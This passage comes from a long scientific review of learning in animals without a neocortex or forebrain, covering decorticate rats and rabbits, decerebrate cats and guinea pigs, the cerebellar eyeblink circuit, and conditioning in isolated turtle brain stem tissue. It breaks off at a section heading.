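One likely reason is that the lit lever attracted them. Jaldow and Oakley cite an earlier experiment by Eames and Oakley in which a lever lit up as a signal for food, and rats without a neocortex touched it more than normal rats did. If the light also attracted them here, they would have found it harder to stay away from the lever for 12 seconds.

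This explanation also raises doubt about what the rats had originally learned. A rat that approaches and handles a lever because its light signals milk shows classical conditioning, even if it appears to be working for a reward. Some of the pressing may have been of this kind, which could help explain why the rats learned to press so quickly. Classical conditioning is unlikely to explain the later training, in which early presses postponed the milk and the rats came to make fewer of them.

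Normal rats also used the time between presses more effectively. Jaldow and Oakley watched all the animals during the last sessions. After a press, the most successful sham-operated rat usually crossed to the other side of the box and gnawed the cover of the light above the unlit lever, which kept it busy and away from the working lever. The most successful rat without a neocortex went through long, varied sequences of brief activities, such as rearing, grooming and sniffing the floor, which took it all over the box.

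Jaldow and Oakley suggest that the rats without a neocortex could not learn to go to a particular place and wait there. They also mention possible problems with attention, sensation and movement. These rats took almost a second to start licking after a successful press, compared with a quarter of a second for the sham-operated rats. The rats without a neocortex could have had a sense of time under any of these explanations, and their improvement suggests that they did.

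### Food, shocks and current to the brain

David Oakley's *Learning with Food Reward and Shock Avoidance in Neodecorticate Rats* (1979) describes rats without a neocortex learning tasks for food and learning to avoid shocks. In one of Oakley's food experiments, described in the review *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem*, rats that had lost 98.8% of the neocortex learned to run through an apparatus with two doors in about as many trials as normal rats.

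Bryan Kolb and Ian Whishaw reported in 1981 that rats without a cortex also learned to avoid a source of shock. However, classical conditioning alone could keep a rat away from an object that has shocked it, because the sight of the object would come to trigger fear. The rat need not have learned that any particular action prevents the shock. Oakley's milk experiment is better evidence that rats without a neocortex can learn from the consequences of what they do.

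In 1973 and 1974, Joseph Huston and Alexander Borbély removed most of the forebrain from rats, including structures that decorticate rats keep, such as the basal ganglia. These animals are often called "thalamic", but Divac (1980) explains in *Functions of the neostriatum* that the name is misleading. The thalamus degenerates almost entirely once the cortex and the neostriatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia, are gone. The hypothalamus is then the highest part of the brain to survive largely intact.

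Food is a poor reward for rats missing most of the forebrain. Divac reports that they could gnaw but never ate of their own accord, whereas rats that had lost only the cortex did eat. Huston and Borbély instead used electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus as the reward. James Olds and Peter Milner had discovered in 1954 that intact rats will press a lever to send a weak current into certain parts of their own brains. *The thalamic rat* (1974) reports that rats missing most of the forebrain also learned to perform actions that brought them the current.

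*Hypothalamic self-stimulation in rats with one hemisphere isolated anterior to the midbrain* (1983) describes a more drastic operation, in which researchers removed the telencephalon, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex and basal ganglia, from one side of the brain. On the other side, they left the forebrain in place but cut it off from the brain stem on that side. The rats still worked for stimulation of the hypothalamus on either side, although neither side had a cortex normally connected to the brain stem.

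These experiments suggest that some operant learning needs neither the cortex nor the basal ganglia. They are weaker evidence about ordinary rewards such as milk. An intact rat has to smell, taste and swallow milk before the milk can affect its behavior, and an electrode bypasses these steps. Current in the hypothalamus can also directly make an animal move, so it is especially important to show that the animal repeats one particular movement and is not just more active. Whether the current feels good to an animal with so little brain left is a separate question.

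### What the rats lose

Whishaw summarised many years of observations in the chapter *The Decorticate Rat* (1990). After recovery, a rat without a cortex can look normal to a casual observer when it is in its cage. It stands, climbs, grooms and sleeps in the usual postures. In his review *Consciousness Without a Cerebral Cortex* (2007), Björn Merker adds that such rats can mate with normal partners, although parts of the usual behaviour are missing or clumsy. In *The role of the cortex in play fighting by rats*, Pellis, Pellis and Whishaw compared normal rats with rats that had lost the cortex soon after birth. The operated rats still attacked and defended themselves in play, but they pinned each other down less often.

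Other abilities are lost or badly impaired. The rats do not hoard food, and they have trouble reaching it with the tongue or grasping it with a paw. Females that lost the cortex as newborns can raise their young, but they do some of it poorly.

The most important loss for the study of learning is place learning, the ability to find a spot from its position among distant landmarks. In 1984 Whishaw and Kolb tested rats in a pool of cloudy water with a platform they could climb onto. Rats with and without a cortex learned to swim straight to the platform when they could see it. When it was hidden just below the surface, normal rats learned where it was from the objects around the room, but rats without a cortex did not.

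A rat may need its cortex for one task but not for another, even when both have the same reward. The lever experiments therefore don't show that the cortex contributes nothing to a rat's learning.

### Surgery and recovery

Oakley's group removed the neocortex by pial stripping. The surgeon peels away the pia, a thin membrane on the surface of the brain that contains the blood vessels supplying the cortex, and the cortex beneath dies. *A robust role for motor cortex*, a review of research on movement, notes that cutting or sucking out the cortex can also damage deeper regions and passing nerve fibres. Pial stripping is meant to minimise this damage.

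Every method of removing the cortex also affects other parts of the brain. Cells in the thalamus that used to send their fibres to the cortex die, and other regions lose much of their input. When a rat fails a task, the missing cortex may therefore not be the direct cause. A success is easier to interpret, because the rat has managed it despite all the damage. However, *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* warns that a small remnant of the target area can sometimes preserve part of an ability. Jaldow and Oakley's rats had between 0.6% and 1.7% of the neocortex left, and such small remnants are unlikely to have performed the functions of the whole neocortex.

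The rats tended not to eat or drink at first after surgery, so Jaldow and Oakley fed them by hand and gave them water for 10 to 14 days. Without this care, many would probably have died. A researcher who tested them in the first week might have wrongly concluded that rats need a neocortex to eat.

Jaldow and Oakley began the training 14 to 16 weeks after the operation. *Automated dissection of permanent effects of hippocampal or prefrontal lesions* gives two weeks to a month as the usual recovery time for rodents. A long wait lets swelling and shock subside, but it also gives the rest of the brain time to reorganise. The results therefore show what the remaining brain can do after months of adjustment, not that a normal rat learns to press a lever without using its cortex.

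This limits what we can infer from the rats about normal learning. It matters less to the argument about awareness, because one sound case of learning without a neocortex is enough, whatever the mechanism.

A greater difficulty is that the surgery leaves other parts of the brain in place, including the hippocampus and the basal ganglia. Divac describes evidence that the basal ganglia can take over some of the functions of the cortex in rats. In a delayed alternation task, a rat must go left, wait and then go right. Rats became worse at this after damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, but then recovered. When researchers later damaged the connected part of the neostriatum, which is in the basal ganglia, the impairment returned and lasted for as long as they tested the rats.

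Adult monkeys, by contrast, usually could not relearn tasks of this sort at all after losing the prefrontal cortex, so the neostriatum apparently could not support relearning alone. Monkeys that had lost the prefrontal cortex in infancy did much better. Divac concludes that deeper structures are more independent of the cortex in rats than in cats or adult monkeys. How well a rat learns without a neocortex therefore may not show what a person could learn without one.

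Some of the rats in Kolb and Whishaw's 1981 experiment had lost the cortex in infancy and others as adults. Overall, the two groups were about equally impaired in both learned and natural behaviour. Young brains often recover better than adult ones from smaller injuries, but here an early operation seems to have given the rest of the brain little general advantage.

### Mice that never had a cortex

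Markus Meister's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology studies mice that, because of a genetic mutation, are born without a hippocampus or most of the neocortex. These mice have had no surgery, so scar tissue and surgical shock cannot explain their behavior, but their brains have developed abnormally from the start.

*Mice in the Manhattan Maze* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2024) describes a maze with two layers of 11 parallel corridors. The corridors in one layer run at right angles to those in the other, like streets and avenues. Mice cross between the layers through holes in a sheet, so the experimenters can make a new maze by changing the sheet. Thirsty mice ran back and forth between two water spouts, and each trip required nine correct turns.

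Normal mice learned their first route after about ten round trips. The mutants took two to three times as long to solve the maze, but they also found the shortest routes in several mazes. They learned later mazes faster than the first, and one mutant went straight to the water in a familiar maze after a 34-day break.

The mutants' main difficulty was finding the reward for the first time. *Cognition Without Cortex* (Zheng, Turan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this took them about three times as long as it took normal mice, but that, like normal mice, they needed only one success to learn a short route back. An earlier summary, *Life without Cortex* (Zheng, Turan and colleagues, 2024), describes their behaviour as more repetitive and less exploratory. The mutants could hunt prey and flee from a threat, but they were clumsy with their forepaw digits and did not take shelter after fleeing.

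Mice with neither a hippocampus nor most of the neocortex find their way through a maze well, which is surprising because Whishaw and Kolb's rats could not find a hidden platform in a pool. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the contrast. The maze walls limit a mouse to a few choices at each junction, and it can learn what to do at each one. A rat in open water has to work out the right direction from distant landmarks, often from a new starting point. The mutant mice may also have developed other ways of solving spatial problems. It would help to know how they do in the pool.

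Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, argue that the rest of the brain has little chance to reorganise during a task that takes only a few hours. This is a good reason to doubt that long training rewired the mutants to solve the maze. However, their brains could have reorganised before the experiment, since they had been growing without a cortex since before birth.

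### Removing the cortex and silencing it

Silencing a region for a few minutes or hours gives the brain much less time to adjust than removing the region surgically, and the results often differ.

Russell, in *The differential role of the cerebral cortex in classical and instrumental conditioning*, disabled the cortex of one hemisphere in rats for hours using spreading depression, an early method that relies on waves of reduced activity. A buzzer sounded for five seconds before a mild shock to the rats' front legs, and they came to breathe faster when they heard it. Rats with one hemisphere depressed and normal rats both learned this in about 15 trials. On the third day, Russell depressed the other hemisphere instead, and the rats still responded to the buzzer.

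Russell also taught rats to escape a shock by running down an alley to a safe box. Normal rats needed 5 trials to learn the first step, leaving the start box, while rats with one hemisphere depressed needed 10. The second group learned the later steps at a normal rate, so slow running does not explain the delay. When Russell depressed the other hemisphere instead on the third day, the rats had to learn the whole escape again. They still showed fear in the start box, so they seemed to recognise the place without knowing what to do there.

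Russell concluded that operant learning and memory depend on the cortex, while classical conditioning does not. Oakley's rats show that some operant learning does not need the cortex. Both results make sense if an intact rat uses its cortex to learn an action and a rat without one learns in some other way. If so, decorticate and normal rats may press the same lever for different reasons, and decorticate rats are a poor guide to how normal rats learn.

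Suddenly silencing a brain region can mislead researchers too, because it also disturbs the regions that normally receive its signals. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes an example from a songbird. Switching off one forebrain area disrupted the bird's behaviour, but only because this upset activity in a second area. The behaviour recovered once the second area had adjusted, even though the first was still switched off, so the first area was not essential for the behaviour.

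Hearing experiments show a similar pattern. Briefly silencing the auditory cortex can stop mice from detecting sounds. But in *Midbrain encodes sound detection behavior without auditory cortex*, seven mice with permanent damage to the auditory cortex on both sides detected sounds about as well as nine undamaged mice. Either the midbrain can normally detect sounds alone, or it learns to do so after the injury.

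For harder discriminations, the cortex seems to matter more, particularly during learning. In *Secondary Somatosensory Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not Execution* (Pandey, Kang and colleagues, 2026), mice searched for food buried in one of two bowls that differed only in their outer texture. The mice could not learn which texture meant food while a drug suppressed either of two cortical touch areas. Once mice had learned the difference, they no longer needed the secondary area to choose correctly. In *Distinct roles of cortical layer 5 subtypes in associative learning*, silencing the primary touch area likewise badly impaired learning that a touch signalled a reward, but did not affect mice that had already mastered the task. The researchers think the memory may be stored in the striatum.

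This difference between learning and performance also appears when brain tissue is permanently lost rather than temporarily silenced. Risa Kawai and colleagues reported in 2015 that rats without a motor cortex could not learn to press a lever twice with a 0.7-second pause in between, but rats that had already learned the timing kept it after losing the same region. Simpler pressing is less easily disrupted. In *Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions*, damage to a neighbouring area had little effect on how mice learned to press a lever for food.

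Some discriminations need the cortex even after training. The mice in *A tactile discrimination task to study neuronal dynamics in freely-moving mice* used their whiskers to judge the width of a gap, and they needed the whisker area of the cortex both to learn the task and to perform it. The researchers had first tried sandpapers of different roughness, but the mice did just as well after losing their whiskers because they were telling the sandpapers apart by smell. An animal in a lesion experiment could likewise succeed by solving a different problem from the one the experimenter intended.

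Whether an animal needs its cortex for a given task may depend on its past experience. In *Cognitive experience alters cortical involvement in goal-directed navigation*, Arlt, Barroso-Luque and Kira (2022) gave mice different kinds of training before setting them all the same navigation task. The earlier training affected which areas of the cortex the mice relied on and helped determine whether they needed those areas at all.

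## Dogs, rabbits and cats without a cortex

Long before Oakley trained rats without a neocortex, Pavlov (1927) concluded in *Conditioned Reflexes* that conditioning takes place in the cortex. He wrote that removing the whole cortex turns a dog into a "comparatively simple reflex machine". In his account, such a dog keeps its inborn reflexes, such as salivating when food touches its tongue, but loses its learned responses. If Pavlov had been right, decorticate animals could not learn, so they could not be examples of learning without awareness.

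### The dogs

Pavlov relied partly on the physiologist Zeliony, who found no conditioning in a decorticate dog in work published around 1911. Pavlov's own lecture describes dogs that had lost only part of the cortex. One dog, which lacked the front part on both sides, heard a bubbling sound with every meal but still did not reliably salivate at the sound after more than 500 repetitions.

The same dog could learn other things. After the experimenters had repeatedly put acid in its mouth, plain water also made it salivate, which does not happen in an untrained dog. They then sounded a tone whenever they gave water without acid, and after 64 repetitions the dog no longer salivated at water when it heard the tone. A sound could therefore suppress the dog's saliva, even though no sound ever came to trigger it. Testing only for salivation at a sound would have missed this learning. Pavlov credited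 it to the remaining cortex, although that had badly wasted away by the time the dog died.

Culler and Mettler (1934), in *Observations upon Conduct of a Thalamic Dog*, described a dog that had lost its cortex but kept its thalamus. They used almost a hundred animals over nearly three years to produce such a dog. It did not react to pistol shots for eight days after the operation. It never ate or drank of its own accord, and from the tenth day it walked in circles and had occasional convulsions.

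On the 11th day, Culler and Mettler began to pair a loud bell with a shock to a forepaw. At first the dog only moved its ears at the bell. On the last day of testing, it responded on 20 of 25 trials with the movements it had developed during training. Its response was doubtful on two trials and absent on three. Culler and Mettler killed the dog on the 19th day and examined its brain. A few scraps of cortex remained, but they had lost their connections.

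The 20 responses are weaker evidence of learning than they appear. Culler and Mettler do not mention a period of unpaired bells and shocks, so the dog may have just become jumpy. Its hearing had also returned only the day before training began, so some of its growing reaction to the bell could have come from continuing recovery rather than learning.

Experiments on other dogs strengthen the case. Zeliony changed his mind after further experiments with a colleague, published in 1929 and 1930. In 1936 Edward Girden, Mettler, Culler and a colleague reported that a decorticate dog had learned to respond to sounds, warmth and touch. In 1948 Bromiley described another dog, which had lost its neocortex and learned to lift its leg at a signal that came before a shock. One healthy exception would have refuted Pavlov's claim, but these animals were so sick and damaged that it helps to have several.

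### Rabbits and the third eyelid

From the 1970s, researchers mostly used rabbits for this work. A rabbit has a third eyelid, the nictitating membrane, which slides across the eye when the eyeball pulls back into its socket. Researchers record this movement by sewing a small loop of nylon into the membrane and running a thread from the loop to a sensor on the rabbit's head (Desmond, 1982, *Neuronal control of the classically conditioned nictitating membrane response in rabbit*).

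The rabbit's membrane rarely moves between trials, and before training it does not move in response to a tone. Desmond adds that shocks alone do not make the rabbit so jumpy that it moves the membrane at any sound. A response to the tone is therefore much better evidence of learning than the movements of Culler and Mettler's dog.

Oakley and Ian Steele Russell reported in 1972 that rabbits without a neocortex could learn this response. Oakley had reported operant learning in such rabbits the year before. Desmond (1985), in *The classically conditioned nictitating membrane response*, reviews the classical experiments and concludes that losing nearly all of the neocortex impairs neither learning nor memory of the response. The main deficit was that the rabbits took longer to respond after the signal began.

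The decorticate rats' brains had months to reorganise before training. But if a rabbit learns with its cortex in place and still responds after losing it, at least part of what it learned must have been stored outside the cortex from the start.

The cortex may still make such memories last longer. Krylov (1959), in *Conditioned reflexes in decorticate rabbits*, taught rabbits to make a "shaking off" movement at a signal. The decorticate rabbits also learned to tell this signal from a bell that struck 60 times a minute. Their responses were less stable than those of intact rabbits and disappeared during a nine-month break, while the intact rabbits kept theirs. The decorticate rabbits did shake more reliably, but the intact rabbits tended to run away instead, which was probably a more sensible response to something unpleasant.

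Temporarily disabling the cortex gives a different result. In *Spreading depression vs lesion effects of KCl on classical conditioning*, Sunenshine and Schwartz compared two groups of trained rabbits with cortical damage from potassium chloride, a salt that also sets off waves of reduced activity. The damage alone did not affect the learned blink, but rabbits tested during the waves blinked much less at the signal. The sudden disturbance probably disrupted other regions that can work without the cortex, as with the songbird whose behaviour recovered while one brain area was still switched off.

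### Inhibition and reversal

A rabbit needs to learn only one association to blink at a tone that precedes a shock. Researchers also wanted to know whether decorticate rabbits could learn to blink at some signals but not others.

In differential conditioning, a shock follows one signal but not another, so general jumpiness cannot explain why an animal blinks more at one signal than the other. In reversal, the experimenter then swaps the two signals. The animal must stop responding to the first and start responding to the second, which its earlier learning makes harder. Reversal also rules out the possibility that one signal was more startling.

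Conditioned inhibition is harder in another way, because the animal has to withhold its blink at a light that usually triggers one. A shock follows the light when it appears alone, but not when a tone accompanies it. The Rescorla-Wagner rule describes how the animal could learn this. If the light starts with a strength of 1 and the tone with 0, the animal expects 1 on the first trial with both and gets 0, so the error is −1. With a learning rate (αβ) of 0.2, the light falls to 0.8 and the tone to −0.2. Further shocks after the light alone bring the light back towards 1, while the tone becomes more negative on later trials with both. Training ends with the light at 1 and the tone at −1, which sum to 0, so the animal expects no shock when they appear together.

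In 1974, Oakley and Russell tested differential and reversal conditioning in rabbits that had lost part of the neocortex. In 1980, John Moore and colleagues, including Oakley and Russell, studied conditioned inhibition in decorticate rabbits. Desmond counts both among the experiments in which the loss of cortex did not prevent normal learning.

The hippocampus seems to matter more for harder tasks. According to Desmond, rabbits without it learn simple delay conditioning normally but have trouble with reversal. They also differ from normal rabbits in blocking, the effect Kamin found in rats. Ross, Orr and colleagues (1984), in *Hippocampectomy disrupts acquisition and retention of learned conditional responding*, found a similar pattern in animals that had lost both the hippocampus and some neocortex. These animals learned simple associations and an ordinary discrimination, but never a conditional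 discrimination, in which one signal determines what another means. So an animal that learns simple pairings after brain damage may still have lost much of its ability to learn more complicated relations.

### Cutting off the whole forebrain

Decorticate rabbits keep the thalamus and basal ganglia, which could be doing the learning, but decerebration rules out both. In 1977 Robert Norman, Jennifer Buchwald and Jaime Villablanca reported that decerebrate cats could learn to blink at a tone and to distinguish it from another. The cats had no working connection between the forebrain and the muscles that close the eye, so the discrimination must have taken place in the brain stem and cerebellum.

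In 1987, Michael Mauk and Richard Thompson trained rabbits first and then decerebrated them, and the rabbits kept their learned blinks. Since the test came soon after the operation, the lower brain had little time to reorganise. This is good evidence that much of what a rabbit needs for the learned blink is stored below the forebrain in normal animals too.

In *Purkinje cell activity during classical eyeblink conditioning in decerebrate guinea pigs*, Kotani, Kawahara and Kirino (2006) gave one group of decerebrate guinea pigs paired signals and unconditioned stimuli until the animals responded on more than 80% of trials. A control group, of a kind the early dog experiments lacked, received about as many of each in a pseudorandom order. The researchers also recorded from Purkinje cells in the cerebellum. As training went on, these cells tended to fire less at the signal in the paired group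 and more in the control group. In most of the cells whose firing fell because of the pairing, the timing of the decrease matched that of the blink.

Limited damage to the forebrain can impair learning more than disconnecting all of it. Desmond describes rabbits that had great difficulty with eyeblink conditioning after losing about two thirds of the front part of the caudate nucleus, a part of the basal ganglia. Damage to the septal nuclei, which disturbs the hippocampus, can also slow learning, even though the same learning survives removal of the hippocampus. One explanation is that a malfunctioning region sends disruptive signals to the rest of the brain, and removing or disconnecting the region stops them. A patient or animal that fails to learn after a brain injury may therefore still have an intact circuit for learning.

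### The circuit for a learned blink

Thompson and Steinmetz (2009), in *The Role of the Cerebellum in Classical Conditioning of Discrete Behavioral Responses*, review three decades of research on how the lower brain does this. The reflex blink has a short path of its own. A puff of air activates the trigeminal nucleus, which receives sensation from the face, and this activates the neurons that close the eye. The learned blink takes a longer route:

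1. Mossy fibres carry the tone's signals from the pons to the cerebellum.
2. Climbing fibres carry the puff's signals there from the inferior olive, which receives them from the trigeminal nucleus.
3. The two sets of signals meet in the cerebellar cortex and in the interpositus nucleus, a cluster of cells beneath it. After training, interpositus cells fire at the tone, shortly before the eye closes.
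4. The interpositus nucleus activates the red nucleus in the midbrain, which activates the neurons that close the eye.

Destroying about one cubic millimetre of the interpositus nucleus permanently abolishes the learned blink but leaves the reflex blink intact. Some animals were trained daily for up to a year after such damage and never relearned the response. Damage on one side affects the learned blink only in the eye on that side, so deafness or drowsiness does not explain the loss.

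Temporarily inactivating parts of the brain helps to show where the learning happens. If researchers switch off the interpositus nucleus during training, the animal later has to start learning from the beginning. If they switch off the red nucleus instead, the animal does not blink at the tone during training but does once the red nucleus is working again. The red nucleus is therefore needed to produce the learned blink but not to learn it.

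Steinmetz and colleagues replaced the tone with an electric current to the fibres from the pons and the puff with a current, 250 milliseconds later, to the inferior olive. Depending on where the second electrode was, its current made the animal blink, turn its head or bend a limb, and the animal learned to make the same movement in response to the first current. Stimulation just above the olive also caused movements, but the animals did not learn to make them in response to a signal. This kind of learning therefore requires a stimulus that activates the right pathway, not just one that makes the animal move.

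The circuit also seems to contain something like the prediction error in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The interpositus nucleus sends inhibitory fibres back to the olive. As an animal learns to expect the puff, these fibres reduce the olive's response to it, which weakens the teaching signal. If a tone already predicts the puff, the animal should then learn nothing about an added light, an effect called blocking. In 1998, Jeansok Kim and colleagues used a drug to stop the inhibition while they trained animals with the tone and light together, and blocking disappeared. In *Inhibition of the inferior olive during conditioned responses in the decerebrate ferret*, Hesslow and Ivarsson describe the same inhibition in an animal whose forebrain was disconnected. An animal apparently doesn't need a forebrain to adjust this kind of learning to what it already expects.

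Researchers still dispute parts of this account. John Welsh and John Harvey argued in 1989 that damage to the interpositus nucleus weakens blinking in general rather than the memory. Thompson and Steinmetz reply that when researchers reduced the air puff until the reflex blink was no stronger than the learned one, the damage still abolished only the learned blink. This reply is convincing because a general weakness should have affected both blinks.

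Researchers also disagree about the olive. Yeo, Hardiman and Glickstein (1986), in *Classical conditioning of the nictitating membrane response of the rabbit*, damaged it in 15 trained rabbits. Damage to certain parts abolished the learned response and prevented new learning, but the rabbits still responded to the shock. In Thompson's laboratory, smaller lesions made the learned blink fade over several days, as if the air puffs had stopped. Thompson and Steinmetz suspect that larger lesions also disrupt the cerebellum. Gradual fading fits the idea that the olive provides a teaching signal better than immediate loss does, but both results suggest that the animal needs the olive to learn.

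It is less certain how the tone signal reaches the pons. In rats, damage to part of the auditory thalamus severely impairs learning to blink at a tone, but decerebrate cats learned to do so with no thalamus connected to the brain stem. The signal must therefore have more than one route to the pons, and decerebrate animals may depend on a route that is less important in normal animals.

In 1990, Thomas Kelly, James Bloedel and a colleague reported that rabbits could learn a conditioned blink after losing both the forebrain and the cerebellum. Thompson's group questioned whether those blinks were conditioned responses. There is strong evidence that mammals normally need the cerebellum for this learning, but experiments on turtle tissue have reopened the question of whether other animals do.

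### When the tone ends too early

The circuit works best when the tone is still sounding as the puff arrives. If the tone stops half a second before the puff, its signal in the pons may have faded by the time the olive responds. One explanation for the forebrain's role is that prefrontal neurons keep firing during the gap and pass this activity to the pons, so the cerebellum receives a signal that lasts until the puff.

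The lesion evidence fits this explanation. *Trace Eyeblink Conditioning in Mice* (Siegel, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) found that three quarters of the mice tested could learn across a 250-millisecond gap, and that this learning depended on the prefrontal cortex as well as the cerebellum. *Post-Training Lesions of the Medial Prefrontal Cortex Interfere with Subsequent Performance* (Simon, Knuckley and colleagues, 2005) showed that rabbits also perform worse if they lose part of the prefrontal cortex after learning the task.

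However, animals can sometimes learn without a forebrain. In an earlier experiment, *Trace eyeblink conditioning in decerebrate guinea pigs*, Kotani, Kawahara and Kirino (2003) used a 350-millisecond tone and a shock near the eye, with gaps of up to half a second between them. Decerebrate animals learned readily with no gap or a 100-millisecond gap. With a half-second gap they needed many more trials, and they blinked inconsistently even after learning. They learned more easily with the half-second gap if the researchers started with a shorter gap and lengthened it in steps.

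These results add to the doubts about using trace conditioning to test for awareness in unresponsive patients. But the patients had far fewer trials than the guinea pigs needed, so fast trace learning might still be informative.

The forebrain can also matter when there is no gap. *Reevaluating the Role of the Hippocampus in Delay Eyeblink Conditioning* reports that guinea pigs with damage to the hippocampus learned more slowly than normal when the tone was soft, but not when it was loud. In 1974 Charles Woody and colleagues trained cats to blink at a click that came before a tap on the forehead. Cats with damage to the motor cortex blinked at the click on fewer than 25% of trials, while undamaged cats reached 60%. Desmond notes that this task had a gap between the click and the tap, and that different stimuli may depend on different parts of the brain.

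### What the circuit leaves open

An animal can learn to protect its eye through a pathway that bypasses the cortex. If feeling requires a cortex, a decerebrate guinea pig that learns to blink is clearly learning without feeling. But the experiments do not test whether feeling requires a cortex, and the guinea pig would behave the same way whether or not its brain stem could support some kind of experience.

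In an intact animal, the air puff or shock also affects the rest of the brain. Thompson and Kim, in *Memory systems in the brain and localization of a memory*, point out that several memory systems usually work at once, each learning something different about the situation. *Differential Effects of Cerebellar, Amygdalar, and Hippocampal Lesions on Classical Eyeblink Conditioning* (2004) describes a theory that in eyeblink training the animal first learns to fear the signal and then learns the precise movement of the eyelid. If the theory is right, a rat may fear a tone well before it blinks in response, and a researcher who records only the eyelid will miss the fear.

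We also can't infer much about other actions from this circuit. After the main output of the cerebellum was cut, cats no longer bent a foreleg as they had learned to, but they could still bat at a ball. An animal might make a conditioned movement with no feeling involved and still need feeling to decide what to pursue or avoid.

Feeling may not be enough for this learning either. An animal with a damaged inferior olive still blinks at a puff of air, and its pathways from the face to the forebrain are intact. It may well find the puff as unpleasant as before, but it no longer learns to close its eye in time.

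Human volunteers learn to blink with the help of the cerebellum and can say that they feel the puffs, which is the clearest reason not to infer an absence of feeling from the circuit. Thompson and Steinmetz write that their findings apply equally to humans, as far as researchers have tested them.

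## The isolated brain stem of the turtle

Keifer, Armstrong and Houk took the brain stem and cerebellum out of a turtle, kept them alive in a dish and trained them with electric pulses (*In vitro classical conditioning of abducens nerve discharge in turtles*, 1995). They removed far more than is removed from a decerebrate guinea pig, which still has a body and a disconnected forebrain in its skull. The turtle tissue had no forebrain, eyes, ears or muscles, but it came to respond to a signal that regularly preceded a shock.

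### Why turtles

A piece of brain in a dish has no blood supply, so its oxygen has to soak in from the surrounding fluid. The middle of a thick piece of mammal brain soon dies, so researchers usually work with slices less than half a millimetre thick. Turtles can go without oxygen for a remarkably long time. According to the summary of a research grant on Grantome, this allowed researchers to keep large, intact parts of a vertebrate's nervous system working in isolation. *Primetime for Learning Genes* (Keifer, 2017) reports that the turtle tissue lasts for hours or days. Earlier simple preparations for studying learning in a dish came from marine molluscs.

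The 1995 preparation was a whole brain stem with the cerebellum attached. Later preparations were smaller, but they were still solid blocks with the stumps of the nerves in place. A pulse applied to the stump of the auditory nerve therefore enters the brain by its normal route and can reach a motor nerve through the animal's own connections. People often describe these experiments as conditioning in a slice of brain stem, but slicing cuts many of those connections.

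Brain slices can also be conditioned. Gornov, Moulin and Johansson (2026), in *Classical conditioning of Purkinje cell responses in vitro*, used slices of mouse cerebellum. They repeatedly stimulated one set of fibres to a Purkinje cell as the signal, then the climbing fibre as the unconditioned stimulus. The cell came to fire less during the signal, much as Purkinje cells do in live animals. The turtle preparation contains the whole path from sensory nerve to motor nerve, so its learned response is closer to a blink.

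### Training the tissue

Keifer, Armstrong and Houk replaced the tone with a one-second train of pulses to the auditory nerve, and the air puff with a single shock to the trigeminal nerve, which carries sensation from the face. They recorded from the abducens nerve on the same side, which in turtles controls the muscles that move the eye, the third eyelid and the outer eyelid. A burst of firing in this nerve took the place of a blink. Physiologists call this response "fictive" because the nerve fires as it would during a movement but is not connected to a muscle.

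*MeCP2 regulates Tet1-catalyzed demethylation, CTCF binding, and learning-dependent alternative splicing* (Zheng, Ambigapathy and Keifer, 2017) describes the version that Keifer's laboratory later used. The train consists of about 100 pulses, too weak to make the abducens nerve fire before training. The shock comes 20 milliseconds after the train ends, and the next pair begins about 30 seconds later, so a session of 50 pairs takes 25 minutes. A burst counts as a conditioned response only if it occurs during the train and exceeds twice the baseline level. The 20-millisecond gap technically makes this trace conditioning, but it is so short that the task is much more like delay conditioning.

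In the 1995 experiment, conditioned responses became more frequent with training in 60% of the preparations. That figure alone is weak evidence, because random drift could also produce a rise in some of them. The controls are more convincing. Keifer and colleagues stimulated the auditory nerve alone, alternated the two stimuli, or gave the shock before the train. None of these procedures produced conditioning, and tissue that had already learned stopped responding. The reversed order is especially informative because the tissue still received the same two stimuli close together. If the stimuli had merely made the tissue more excitable, their order should not have mattered.

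In the later experiments, control tissue received as many trains and shocks as the trained tissue, but the intervals between them varied randomly from 300 milliseconds to 25 seconds. Rescorla's criticism of unpaired controls mostly does not apply here, because untrained tissue does not fire in response to the train. The control tissue therefore had no response to lose, and any difference between the groups had to come from new responses in the trained tissue.

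Conditioning usually appears in the tissue after about 50 pairings, much sooner than in rabbits. However, the comparison favours the tissue, because a train of electrical pulses excites many auditory fibres at once, far more uniformly than a tone does, and a rabbit in a laboratory is also exposed to other stimuli.

It is less certain that the bursts correspond to a blink that a live turtle would learn. Keifer and colleagues proposed this in 1995 but had not shown it. *Ocular Kinematics Measured by In Vitro Stimulation of the Cranial Nerves* describes how the nerves can still produce movement after death. Researchers remove the brain from an isolated turtle head and rotate the eye by stimulating its nerves. But the fact that a nerve can move an eye does not establish that its bursts match the response a whole turtle would learn. The grant summary lists plans to record from the muscles and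 to condition blinking in alert turtles, which would test this directly.

### Removing more of the brain

In 1995, Keifer and colleagues also bathed the tissue in a dye that active neurons absorb. During conditioning, the dye marked cells in the cerebellum and the red nucleus, which are both part of the mammalian circuit for the learned blink. It did not mark those regions when the tissue produced only unconditioned responses. The turtle seemed to use much the same circuit as a rabbit, although the researchers suspected that some of the learning happened elsewhere in the brain stem.

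Anderson and Keifer (1997) then removed the cerebellum and the red nucleus. The remaining tissue still learned the response, lost it when the stimuli were no longer paired, and learned it again. The cells that had absorbed the dye were therefore active during learning but not necessary for it.

In the complete preparation, a conditioned response began about halfway through the train. Without the cerebellum and red nucleus, it began abnormally early. In a live animal, a blink this early might not protect the eye.

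In 1999 Anderson and Keifer removed the cerebellum, the midbrain and everything above it, and made another cut lower in the brain stem. This left a block about 4 millimetres thick, which may be why people call it a slice, though an ordinary slice is roughly a tenth as thick. The block could still be conditioned. Its responses began too early, but no earlier than when only the cerebellum was removed. They also tended to end after a short burst, apparently because the lower brain stem normally sustains the firing. Anderson and Keifer concluded that the association probably forms where the two signals meet in the reflex circuit, and that the cerebellum and red nucleus control when the response occurs.

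The result is hard to reconcile with the evidence that mammals need the cerebellum for this learning, but turtles may be wired differently. Keifer and Maxim Mokin traced fibres from both the auditory and the trigeminal nerve to endings on the abducens motor neurons, so the two signals can meet on the cells that produce the response. It is also possible that a strong electric train strengthens a connection that a real tone would hardly activate. Training live turtles with tones after removing the cerebellum would help decide between these explanations. Until someone does so, the turtle tissue is weak evidence about where a rabbit or a person stores a learned blink.

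### How the connection becomes stronger

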